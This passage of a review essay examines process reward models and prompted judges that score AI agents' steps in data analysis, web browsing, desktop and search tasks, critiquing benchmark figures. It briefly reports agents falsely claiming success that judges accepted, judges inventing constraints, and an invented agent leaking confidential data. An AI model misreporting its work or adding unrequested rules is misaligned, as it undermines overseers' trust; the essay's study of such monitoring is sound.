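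GenPRM-7B seems to have made almost no difference to a stronger agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it lowered the agent's average score on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, from 40.0% to 37.5%. That average gives each of GAIA's three difficulty levels equal weight, and the hardest level seems to be very small. The published percentages fit a set of 103 questions, only 12 of them at the hardest level, with three runs each. If that was the set used, the agent gave 141 right answers out of 309 without the judge and 140 with it. It gained four on the middle level, and lost two on the easiest and three on the hardest.

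## From mathematics to data analysis, web browsing and other open environments

A tool call comes with a description of the tool, but an agent analysing unfamiliar files can learn what they contain only by opening them. Qiu and colleagues tested how well judges trained on mathematics assess this kind of work, and built a judge, DataPRM, that can open the files itself.

### Choosing among data-analysis runs

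The agents in these tests write code, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. In a pilot study, Qiu and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, a large general model, attempt questions from DABStep, a benchmark of multi-step data analysis. Three judges then chose among its runs: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is a step classifier, and GenPRM-32B and ThinkPRM-14B, which write out a check before scoring a step. Choosing among 16 runs with ThinkPRM raised accuracy from 32.67% for a single run to 40.00%. The percentages fit a subset of 150 questions, so the gain would be 11 questions. None of the three judges beat majority voting.

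The main test used more judges. It covered 450 DABStep questions (inferred from the percentages) and 78 data-analysis tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific work. The table shows the percentage solved when each judge picks one run out of 4, 8 or 16. ReasonFlux-PRM is a classifier for long written reasoning.

| Judge | DABStep, 4 runs | DABStep, 8 runs | DABStep, 16 runs | ScienceAgentBench, 16 runs |
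|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 34.66 | 37.11 | 38.00 | 23.08 |
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 31.56 | 31.56 | 28.22 | 20.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.56 | 26.89 | 24.00 | 19.23 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 29.11 | 26.67 | 23.56 | 19.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.22 | 31.33 | 29.11 | 20.51 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.11 | 32.45 | 34.00 | 17.95 |
| GenPRM-32B | 32.66 | 33.11 | 34.22 | 20.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 33.11 | 35.33 | 36.89 | 24.36 |
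| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 35.55 | 37.56 | 39.77 | 24.36 |
| DataPRM (4B) | 37.11 | 39.77 | 40.89 | 25.64 |

All six judges that learned from mathematics or other written reasoning trail majority voting in every column, and the four classifiers do worse with 16 runs than with four. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and ReasonFlux-PRM-7B seem systematically biased toward wrong runs. With 16 runs, both score more than 5 points below 29.6% on DABStep, which is the starting point implied by DataPRM's advertised gain of 11.28 points and presumably the average for a single run. Qiu and colleagues take the decline with more runs as a sign that existing judges can't tell valid reasoning from hallucination in data analysis, but a judge that merely lacked this ability would in effect pick at random, and its accuracy would stay near that of a single run however many runs it had.

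The rule for combining step scores may be part of the reason. Qiu and colleagues mention the sum and the mean as typical choices but don't say which they used for each judge. A sum would favour long runs, including those where the agent got lost.

### A missing buffer and a missing key

Qiu and colleagues trace the poor results to two kinds of mistake. One is that the judges miss silent errors, as with the earlier map that lacked a risky buffer zone 5.5 km wide. The judge accepted the program's report that it had saved the picture, and marked the step correct. The flaw may have been visible in the code, so a judge limited to text might still have caught it.

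The judges also penalize grounding errors. In one run, the agent had to compare models on a collection of drug-property datasets. Its first step was to load the data and inspect the structure, but the code tried to read a key called "dataset" that didn't exist, and Python returned an error. To find out how often judges treat such steps as fatal, Qiu and colleagues gathered steps with grounding errors from runs that still reached the right answer. The three judges from the pilot study often gave these steps low scores.

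The failed query in the office task showed the same label shift. It is less clear how much the shift hurts selection, because the sample contains only successful runs. If agents that guess at keys also fail more often overall, penalising the guess would help a judge choose between runs. A fair test would compare the scores given to grounding errors in successful and failed runs.

Over-penalising exploration could explain why the classifiers get worse with more candidate runs. Among 16 candidates, it is more likely that one has no error messages because the agent barely looked at the data, and a judge that penalises failed code would choose it. Qiu and colleagues don't check whether the chosen runs were like this.

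### A judge that runs its own checks

For each step, DataPRM reads the task, the run so far and its own earlier verdicts. Much like the agents it judges, it can then write code, run it on the agent's files and read the result, repeating this as needed before giving a score and a reason. It also has two tools for querying other models about documents and images. In the buffer case, DataPRM could use one of these to check what the saved picture shows, whereas a judge that reads only the text would have to rely on the program's message.

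The three-way reward is meant to fix the treatment of exploration. A sound step that advances the solution scores 1. A correctable mistake that produces useful feedback, such as a wrong file path, scores 0.5, and a mistake from which the agent can't recover scores 0. Qiu and colleagues derive these values from a formula that gives equal weight to progress and information:

$$R(a_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G(a_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(a_t)$$

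Here G is 1 if action a_t brings the task closer to completion and 0 otherwise. I is 1 if the result teaches the agent enough about its environment and 0 otherwise. In principle, information is the change in the agent's beliefs about the environment, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs before and after the observation. Nobody can label that change reliably, so I is a yes-or-no label instead. The action that hit the missing key made no progress but revealed something about the file, so it scores 0.5.

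The formula and the written rule can give different scores. Suppose an agent overwrites its only copy of the data and learns from the next error message that the data is gone. The formula gives 0.5 because the agent has gained information, but the rule gives 0 because the mistake is irrecoverable. The written rule is safer for an overseer worried about lasting damage.

To train DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues collected scientific data-analysis files from GitHub and had Qwen3-235B attempt each task four times. They kept a task only if the four answers weren't all the same, since a judge learns little from unanimous answers. Qwen3-235B then drafted step labels and explanations of the errors. Experts checked the explanations for each category of error, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used them as examples when assigning the final scores. This produced just over 7,000 training examples. In 100 spot checks, the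 labels matched human judgment 86% of the time.

Filtering this data further didn't help. Accuracy on DABStep with 16 candidates was 39.34% to 40.00% with three methods for removing unreliable runs, compared with 40.89% for the unfiltered data. Qiu and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than purity, though the differences are only four to seven questions.

### What access adds and what training adds

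DataPRM's headline gains are 11.28 points on DABStep and 7.21 on ScienceAgentBench. Its gains over majority voting across 16 runs are smaller, at 2.89 points (13 questions) and 2.56 points (two tasks). If DataPRM and majority voting differed on 40 of the DABStep questions, the standard error of the gain would be about six questions, so the 13-question gain is probably a real but small improvement, while the two-task gain on ScienceAgentBench could easily be due to chance.

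Qiu and colleagues also tested versions of DataPRM without some of its parts. The table shows the percentage of DABStep questions solved.

| Version | 4 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 33.78 | 38.89 |
| Several turns of code, no environment | 34.00 | 38.89 |
| One turn of code in the environment | 36.22 | 39.77 |
| Several turns of code in the environment | 36.67 | 39.77 |
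| The same with three-way rewards (DataPRM) | 37.11 | 40.89 |

With four runs to choose from, access to the environment adds 2.4 to 2.7 points. With 16, it adds 0.9 points, or four questions, and the three-way reward adds another five questions. Both effects are small compared with DataPRM's lead over the mathematical judges. Even the version that only reasons in writing, without access, solves 38.89%, 4.7 points more than GenPRM-32B, so most of that lead doesn't depend on access.

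The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on agent data, which is the obvious explanation for the rest. The judges have different base models, and DataPRM learned from runs by Qwen3-235B, the same model whose runs it judged in the test. It is unclear whether Qiu and colleagues trained each version separately or took the tools away from one finished judge. A judge that had learned to rely on running code would do worse without it, which would exaggerate the value of tool access.

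In the pilot study, Qiu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-30B to judge steps without training it for the task. It selected better runs when it could execute code in the environment, and better still when it could do so over several turns. In the main test, a prompted Qwen3-235B that also made tool calls reached 39.77% on DABStep. The trained 4-billion-parameter judge scored the same with access to the environment but without three-way rewards, so training seems to have brought it level with a model 58 times its size. None of the six judges trained on mathematics in the test had access, so it remains unknown whether access alone would make such a judge effective.

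Checking the environment takes extra tokens and time. DataPRM uses about 21,500 tokens per sample, three times as many as GenPRM, and takes 24.7 seconds, compared with 14.9 for GenPRM. Qiu and colleagues cut DataPRM's time to 3.3 seconds by running checks in parallel, with an isolated file system for each evaluation. This isolation is easy with a folder of data but much harder with a live website or somebody's mailbox, where a judge's tests could have consequences.

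### Web agents

The main comparisons of judges for web and screen agents do not include judges trained on mathematics. They cover general models, prompted or fine-tuned, and judges trained for the web or the desktop, so a low score shows that the task is hard but is not evidence about transfer from mathematics. Testing mathematical judges on many web tasks would be fairly simple, because agents often read a page as an accessibility tree, a text list of its buttons, links and fields.

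Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, built what they describe as the first process reward model for web navigation. They argue that a judge of finished attempts is of little use here, because an agent that makes eight attempts to book a flight may end up with eight tickets that it can't refund. Web-Shepherd first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals, typically three to five. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then judges whether each item is complete, in progress or neither. With L items on the list, the score is

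$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

where each P is the probability the model gives to that verdict for item l. If a judge is certain that two of four items are complete, one is in progress and one is untouched, the action scores 0.625. Like a chance of success, this score reflects the whole run so far, so it is useful mainly for comparing actions proposed at the same point.

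The training data consists of 40,000 pairs of actions. People wrote the requests and carried them out on real sites, and their actions count as correct. The rejected actions are different ones proposed by language models. Some of these are valid alternatives, such as clicking on a search box before typing in it, and rules removed the ones they could detect.

Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on WebRewardBench, where each case has one correct action and four rejected ones. On tasks from WebArena, a set of copies of common kinds of website, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked the correct action first at every step in 85% of trajectories. GPT-4o did so in 15%, and GPT-4o mini in 5% without a checklist and 15% with one. All the published trajectory percentages for WebArena are multiples of 5, which suggests that there were only 20 trajectories. The measure is also strict, since one misranked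 step fails the whole trajectory. Mean reciprocal rank is more lenient and gives half credit when the correct action is ranked second. On that measure, Web-Shepherd scored 97.8 and GPT-4o with a checklist scored 69.7.

The judge also helped agents complete tasks. In a test of 165 tasks, a GPT-4o mini agent proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest score. It completed 23.64% of the tasks without a judge, 24.24% when GPT-4o mini itself judged the actions with a checklist, and 34.55% with Web-Shepherd, which is 18 more tasks than without a judge. However, Li and colleagues found Web-Shepherd no better than guessing at judging tool calls.

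One of Web-Shepherd's three most common mistakes was to give a low score to scrolling down a page when the scroll would have revealed the information the agent needed. This resembles the way grounding errors were punished in data analysis. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a second model to predict the page that each action would lead to, which gives the judge the information it lacks. A judge trained with these predictions did better than Web-Shepherd and the prompted commercial models. The predictions may be wrong, but they avoid the side effects of real clicks, such as accidental purchases.

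General models look stronger on the larger WebPRMBench. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) built this benchmark from 1,150 choices in four web environments, and a judge must prefer the correct action to all four alternatives. GPT-5 did this in 65.5% of cases. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter judge, which writes out principles for the task before comparing actions, did so in 74.6%. A version built on Qwen3-8B reached 76.66%, according to the *WebArbiter* (2026) model collection.

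Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested in *AgentRewardBench* whether judges can tell if a finished web task succeeded. Six experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories but didn't label individual steps, so this is evidence about outcome judging. None of the 12 judges exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced a judge with higher precision, 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini.

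The errors in AgentRewardBench also matter for step judges, because the judges it tested often believed what the agent wrote about its own work. One user wanted the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a different item but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it, and the judge counted this as a purchase. On the web, mistakes like these are silent errors, since no error message appears to show that the agent is wrong.

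Lù and colleagues also had a judge based on GPT-4o mini look for harmful side effects, such as buying extra products. The experts found side effects in only about 7% of the runs it flagged. The published figures suggest that around 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%, had side effects, so the judge's flags were hardly better than random.

### Screen agents

Computer-use agents operate desktop software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team had people label 346 key steps from these agents' runs as good if they raised the chance of success (182 steps) or bad if they lowered it (164 steps). The team looked for bad steps that seem reasonable. The best of seven vision-language models matched 67.9% of the labels, compared with 52.6% for calling every step good.

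Specialised training didn't help in this test. SE-WSM, a judge trained on 860 runs of Chrome tasks, matched 54.9% of the labels, while the general model it started from matched 55.8% with the same instructions. Its developers attribute this to the narrow training data, which covered 43 tasks in one program. A judge trained on browser tasks can apparently fail to transfer even to spreadsheets, which are closer to browsing than mathematics is.

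The team's analysis of errors suggests that letting judges probe the environment would not fix most mistakes by screen judges. The team attributed only one of 53 errors to missing information. In that run, an agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, and no screenshot could show the file size. A judge with access to the disk could easily have checked it. Faulty reasoning accounted for 19 errors and misread screenshots for 16. These errors come from judgments of whole runs, so the proportions may differ for single steps.

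In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CUAStepBench by labelling every step in 278 runs across 177 applications. Only about 500 of the 5,634 steps are errors. The best system found 43.0% of these errors, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were real errors. Its F1 was 45.7, compared with about 16 for flagging every step. Wan and colleagues kept tasks on which their judge was unsure of the outcome, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary use.

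SeekJudge writes a short text summary of each step, then looks up one screenshot at a time when it needs a detail. It searches the record without interacting with the computer. Wan and colleagues mention two other judges, ProRe and VAGEN, that probe the live environment, but only after the agent has finished. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that use tools and interact with the environment.

*StainFlow* (2026) argues that right-or-wrong step labels are a poor target for screen agents because they leave out much of a step's value, which depends on later states and on the other routes the agent could have taken. It recommends testing whether a judge's scores improve the agents trained on them. Wan and colleagues offer some evidence of that kind. Agents trained with SeekJudge's rewards had an average test-task completion rate 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the benchmark's own success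 rules, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. However, those rewards combined a score for the whole run with the average step score, so the result doesn't show what the step judgments contributed.

### Search agents

One mathematical judge, GenPRM-7B, has been tested on search agents. As the previous section described, it helped one of them a little, but less than a simple confidence measure did. In DataPRM's results, GenPRM-32B also improved on what seems to be the single-run average but did worse than a simpler method that needed no judge.

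The labels that work in mathematics are hard to produce for search. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that the search-engine calls needed for Monte Carlo labels would cost too much. It also argues that the quality of a search can't be captured by marking each step right or wrong. A sensible query may return nothing, while one that repeats an earlier query may still find a useful page.

Developers have therefore changed what they score. SmartSearch, as described in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), rates each query for novelty and usefulness. *SRR-Judge* (2026) rates each thought-action pair and rewrites weak ones. *F²DR* (2026) separately assesses the content an agent gathers, its trajectory and its answer, and reports that open reward models struggle on its benchmark. Longer searches may be harder still, and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* notes that the earlier step-scoring methods it reviews, including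 SmartSearch, had not been tested on questions that take dozens of searches to answer.

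## General models prompted to judge agent steps

Judges trained for one kind of agent work often fail on another. Web-Shepherd did no better than chance on tool calls, and training on Chrome tasks didn't help a judge of desktop software. Retraining a judge for each new setting requires new step labels. Prompting a general language model doesn't, and there is a reasonable argument that it should transfer better too.

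### What written instructions can supply

A step classifier can read a tool description or a company policy if someone includes it in the input. Its output still estimates whatever its training labels recorded, because its definition of a good step stays fixed in its weights. A prompted judge receives the definition as part of its input. If c stands for the instructions and g for the general model, the verdict on step t is

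$$y_t = g_\phi(c, x, s_{1:t})$$

where x is the task and s₁ to s_t are the steps so far. A new labelling rule requires new labels and retraining for a classifier, but only an edited c for a prompted judge. The advantage should therefore be largest under label shift. In the invented office task, the agent copied an outside mailing list into an email with confidential sales figures. One sentence forbidding this might be enough for a prompted judge, while a classifier trained on algebra would need labelled examples of leaks.

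The instructions for AgentProcessBench, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, set specific conventions for judging steps. A tool call that times out is usually neutral, but repeating it unchanged is usually wrong. Breaking a policy in the agent's own instructions is wrong, except for certain formatting rules. An opening greeting counts as correct. A judge is unlikely to learn these conventions from mathematics.

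The argument for prompted judges assumes that the model will follow its instructions even when they conflict with how it would otherwise judge. Instructions also can't supply facts missing from the trajectory. The prompted judges that beat PRMs have mostly been much larger models, including on tool calls, so size may explain much of their lead.

### A thousand labelled trajectories

AgentProcessBench tests prompted judges on the steps of tool-using agents. It contains 200 tasks, 50 from each of four older benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA questions require research on the web and in local files. BFCL tests function calls over several turns. In τ²-Bench, the agent must follow set policies during long conversations with a user. Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task, which gave 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps.

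People labelled each step correct, neutral or incorrect. A correct step is factually right and clearly advances the task. A neutral step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. Incorrect steps include misreading a tool's output and inventing evidence. In one trajectory, the agent accepts a user's claim without calling a tool to verify it. Later steps that depend on an uncorrected mistake also count as incorrect, which the paper calls error propagation.

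Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (Cohen's kappa of 0.767). They could see the official solution and labels suggested by three models, two of which (GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2) are also among the judges tested. Seeing these suggestions could have biased the labels towards them. However, the final labels matched each model's suggestions on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, and a separate group of people who labelled 100 trajectories without suggestions agreed with the original labels on 84.06%. A judge that scores around 84% therefore agrees with the labels about as often as that group did.

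### Scores, and a baseline the paper omits

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning ("thinking") separately. None was a judge trained on mathematics, so the results show how well prompted judges assess agent steps, but not whether they do so better than mathematical PRMs. Fan and colleagues gave each judge the tool definitions and the whole trajectory, but no official solution. They told it to judge each step only by what the agent knew at the time, although it could see what happened afterwards. The test therefore measures review after the fact, which may be easier than approving an action before it runs.

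The table gives step accuracy for selected judges, followed by first-error accuracy over all trajectories. The last row is an estimate for a judge that labels every step as correct.

| Judge | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | All steps | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 75.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 76.7 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 55.0 |
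| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 70.6 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 71.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 72.3 | 70.9 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 70.0 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 59.7 | 45.9 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 39.9 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.3 | 36.6 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 42.1 |
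| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.3 | 22.5 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Every step "correct" | 53 | 38 | 77 | 66 | 63 | – |

Gemini 3 Flash with thinking comes close to the 84% agreement reached by the second group of people. It finds the first error, or correctly reports none, in about two thirds of trajectories. Open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters label 35.3% to 63.2% of steps correctly.

The estimates in the last row come from the paper's published label shares and average run lengths. BFCL, for example, has 148 failed runs averaging 9.6 steps, 64.3% of them correct, and 102 successful runs averaging 11.5 steps, 91.8% of them correct. Approving everything would therefore match

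$$\frac{148 \times 9.6 \times 0.643 + 102 \times 11.5 \times 0.918}{148 \times 9.6 + 102 \times 11.5} \approx 77\%$$

of the labels. A plain average of the four benchmarks gives 58%, but Fan and colleagues pool all the steps when they compute their average, so 63% is the fairer comparison. The published figures are rounded and imply about 2% more steps than the benchmark contains. Only a count of the released labels would give the exact baseline.

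Eight of the 11 open models score below 63%, and Qwen3-8B with thinking scores about 63%. On BFCL, 17 of the 20 models do worse than approving every step, so a step accuracy of 70% there is poor evidence of skill. These models can still be useful, because a judge that catches half the mistakes but rejects some good steps can be far more helpful than one that catches nothing, even if its step accuracy is lower.

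A judge that tends to approve steps also gains some first-error accuracy, because it is right about trajectories that contain no errors. The paper doesn't report the share of such trajectories, so the size of this effect is unknown. Llama-3.2-3B labels only 44.3% of HotpotQA steps correctly but is right about the first error in 58.4% of runs. This is possible because the measure ignores confusion between correct and neutral steps, and 64% of HotpotQA runs succeeded.

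Thinking usually makes judges more accurate. It raised Qwen3-8B's step accuracy by 6.1 points and Gemini's first-error accuracy on BFCL from 40.8% to 64.0%. But GPT-5.2's chat version beat its thinking version on BFCL and τ²-Bench. Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's developers tuned the chat version for dialogue.

### From HotpotQA to GAIA

Most judges are less accurate on GAIA than on HotpotQA, and the gap is larger for weaker judges. Without extended thinking, Gemini 3 Flash's step accuracy is 2.9 points lower on GAIA, and its first-error accuracy is 16.8 points lower. For Qwen3-4B, the drops are 22.8 and 30.0 points. Fan and colleagues attribute this to GAIA's greater complexity, which small models handle badly.

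Part of the drop may come from the mix of labels. A judge that approved every step would score 53% on HotpotQA and 38% on GAIA, losing about 15 points even though its ability to recognise mistakes hadn't changed. The share of successful runs also falls from 64% to 33%, so there are fewer error-free runs, which are easier to get right when measuring first-error accuracy. Gemini with thinking gains 3.9 points of step accuracy on GAIA, as expected of a judge that approves steps less readily.

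### Approving too much

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B with thinking label too many steps as correct, and the bias is stronger in Qwen. Fan and colleagues also found that judges do worst on neutral steps, which they often mistake for correct ones. An exploratory search may not prove useful or useless until several steps later, when the agent uses or ignores what it found.

Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so they can account for only a minority of the 18.4% of steps that Gemini with thinking mislabels. Most of its mistakes must be on steps that people labelled correct or incorrect. The neutral label matters more for its purpose, which is to avoid punishing useful exploration. Marking a reasonable failed query as correct does little harm, but marking a pointless repetition as correct rewards the agent for wasting time.

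Some judges made the opposite mistake, rejecting good steps because they applied the rules too broadly or invented constraints. Fan and colleagues call this overthinking. It is a risk of the long, detailed instructions that make a prompted judge adaptable.

Bias towards approval isn't specific to agents or to prompting. In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct mathematical solutions, producing 2,995 flawed solutions. They measured judges' accuracy separately on right and wrong steps.

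| Judge | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| Math-Shepherd | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 83.6% | 62.8% |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.6% | 69.0% |

The prompted models are less biased towards approving steps than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Some trained judges, such as Skywork-PRM-7B, are heavily biased towards rejecting them. Fitting a classifier's threshold to the new test might correct some of this bias, but a prompted judge that returns only words has no threshold to adjust.

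General models also have trouble detecting true but unnecessary steps in mathematics. On a combined score where guessing gives 50, GPT-4o scored 88.7 when a solution drew an unsound conclusion from its earlier results, but only 52.7 when the solution added a redundant conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 69.6 on redundant conclusions, higher than four of the five prompted models. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that redundant steps look normal on the surface. An agent's unnecessary search would look normal too.

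### Choosing among eight attempts

A biased judge can still be useful for selecting runs if it approves good ones more often than bad ones. Fan and colleagues tested this with eight attempts at each of several GAIA questions. Their percentages suggest there were 53 questions, in which case majority voting would have answered 26 correctly and at least one attempt would have been right on 41.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly under three rules for selecting a run. One rule picks the first run that the judge marks as successful. Another picks the run with the highest share of correct steps, and the third uses step labels to choose among the runs marked as successful. The paper calls the listed models generators, but they were presumably all judging one pool of runs, because the paper gives a single majority-voting score and elsewhere lists the same models as step evaluators.

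| Judge | Verdict on whole run | Share of correct steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 19 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 30 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 29 | 31 |

Combining step labels with the verdict did better than using the verdict alone for all five judges, which supports the paper's conclusion that steps carry extra information. The combined rule did less consistently against majority voting. It won with three judges (by one, five and eight questions), tied with one and lost with another. If the best judge and majority voting disagreed on 16 questions, the eight-question lead would be two standard errors, but it is the largest of 15 results.

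Every judge did worse when runs were scored by the number of correct steps instead of the share. A count favours long runs, and failed GAIA runs average 7.8 steps, while successful ones average 4.0. The share can also mislead when the runs come from different agents. Qwen3-4B succeeded least often of the five agents but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to quit difficult tasks early, before making many mistakes.

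Selection also changed when the judges were told to assess each step independently, without error propagation. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained two questions, its thinking version lost seven and Gemini lost three. Fan and colleagues infer that the propagation rule helps judges strong enough to follow a mistake through its consequences. Editing the instructions takes little effort, but checking whether an edit suits a particular judge still requires labelled runs or tasks with known answers.

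### Training on the benchmark

Fan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a judge on 800 of the trajectories, with step accuracy as the reward. On the other 200, its step accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.6%, above the best open model's 68.5%.

The baseline makes the gain harder to interpret. If the 200 trajectories have the usual mix of labels, the judge started about 8 points below the score for approving everything and finished about 12 points above it. It could have gained the first 8 points by learning to approve more often. First-error accuracy before and after training would help show how much better it got at finding mistakes. Each task also has five trajectories, and the paper doesn't specify whether all five were on the same side of the split. If they weren't, the judge may have learned from other attempts at the tasks it was tested on.

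### How much of the mathematical skill survives

Several prompted models have scores on both AgentProcessBench and ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. Sun and colleagues, who switched off thinking by default, report the ProcessBench scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-8B, and *GPRM* (2026) reports the score for Llama-3.3-70B. The AgentProcessBench scores are also for versions without thinking.

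| Prompted judge | ProcessBench, F1 | AgentProcessBench, first-error accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 | 40.7 | 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 42.1 | 73% |

All three seem to keep about 70% of their mathematics score. However, the mathematics score is F1 and the agent score is first-error accuracy, which makes the agent results look better by comparison. A judge that never flags an error has an F1 of zero, but is still counted as correct on every flawless run under first-error accuracy. On the Olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, Llama-3.3-70B was right on 94.1% of flawless solutions and 31.0% of flawed ones. Its F1 was 46.7, but its plain accuracy on an even mix of the two would be 62.6%.

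A better estimate would subtract the first-error score a judge would get by approving every step, as in the retention formula from the first section. The paper doesn't give that score, so a crude substitute is the 37.5% scored by Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest judge. With this substitute, DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps 17.7 of its 79.8 points, or 22%, while Llama-3.3-70B keeps 8% and Qwen3-8B keeps 5%. These figures depend heavily on the substitute, but they suggest that the small differences between weak judges on AgentProcessBench reflect very little skill at finding errors.

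Length can't explain the whole drop. ProcessBench solutions average 7.1 steps and GAIA trajectories about 6.5, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 finds the first error in only 48.0% of GAIA runs. The steps also differ in content, since an agent's step may contain a long web page. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judge only for its final verdict on a whole solution or run. This also made the judge better at locating errors, but the gains were smaller and less even on AgentProcessBench than in mathematics. The paper offers another explanation for the difference. Checking a mathematical answer usually means checking each line, whereas an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

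Within mathematics, prompted models seem to beat trained judges mainly because they are larger. All five prompted models tested by Li, Yu and colleagues scored higher overall (70.8 to 75.7) than the best PRM (68.0), but the PRMs had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training does better when the base model is the same. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a PRM trained without human step labels beat the prompted version of its own base model by 8 to 14 points of F1 on every part of ProcessBench. Whether to prompt a small model instead of training it therefore depends on how much of this advantage the trained judge loses in a new setting.

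### Newer models

Newer general models judge some agent tasks more accurately, and some are too strict rather than too lenient. On CUARewardBench, which tests judges on key steps by desktop agents, the best model in the original study matched 67.9% of the labels. GPT-5 matched 74.9% in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026). It recognised 86.0% of the bad steps but only 64.8% of the good ones, so it was too strict. The two GPT-6 judges that reported mistakes in eight of ten successful software runs were also too strict. Instructions may partly explain why some judges are stricter than others, since a judge told to look for a mistake will presumably find more of them.

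*CXBench* (2026) tests whether customer-service agents in regulated businesses follow the required process as well as reach the right result. One agent, GLM-5.1, reached the right outcome but broke the process in 67 of 120 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted as a judge, agreed with an expert on 88.33% of 120 traces. The published rates imply that the expert failed 93 traces and passed 27, and that the judge correctly failed 83 and passed 23 of these. A judge that failed every trace would have agreed with the expert on 77.5%, about 11 points less.

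These verdicts cover whole traces. The traces came from the benchmark's development set, so accuracy could be lower on new ones. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra left 92.22% of the combined verdicts unchanged on a larger set of 720 traces. Some of that stability comes from fixed rules that fail a trace whichever model is judging. A process written down in advance is also close to ideal for a prompted judge, because the developer can put most of the standard into the instructions.

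### Work with no checkable answer

Research often has no such standard. An agent deciding which experiment to run can't look up the right choice, and even experienced people disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The models judged plans rather than steps in a trajectory, but an agent doing research would have to make similar judgments along the way.

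Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments made with strong confidence. They then also required the scores of the two proposals in a pair to differ by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. They estimate human agreement at 77% on the remaining 92 pairs.

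The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. This is only narrowly above chance, since the standard error with 92 pairs is about 5 points. The other models scored between about 41% and slightly above chance. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved in both formats. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of research judgment, but the test is too small to rank the models reliably.

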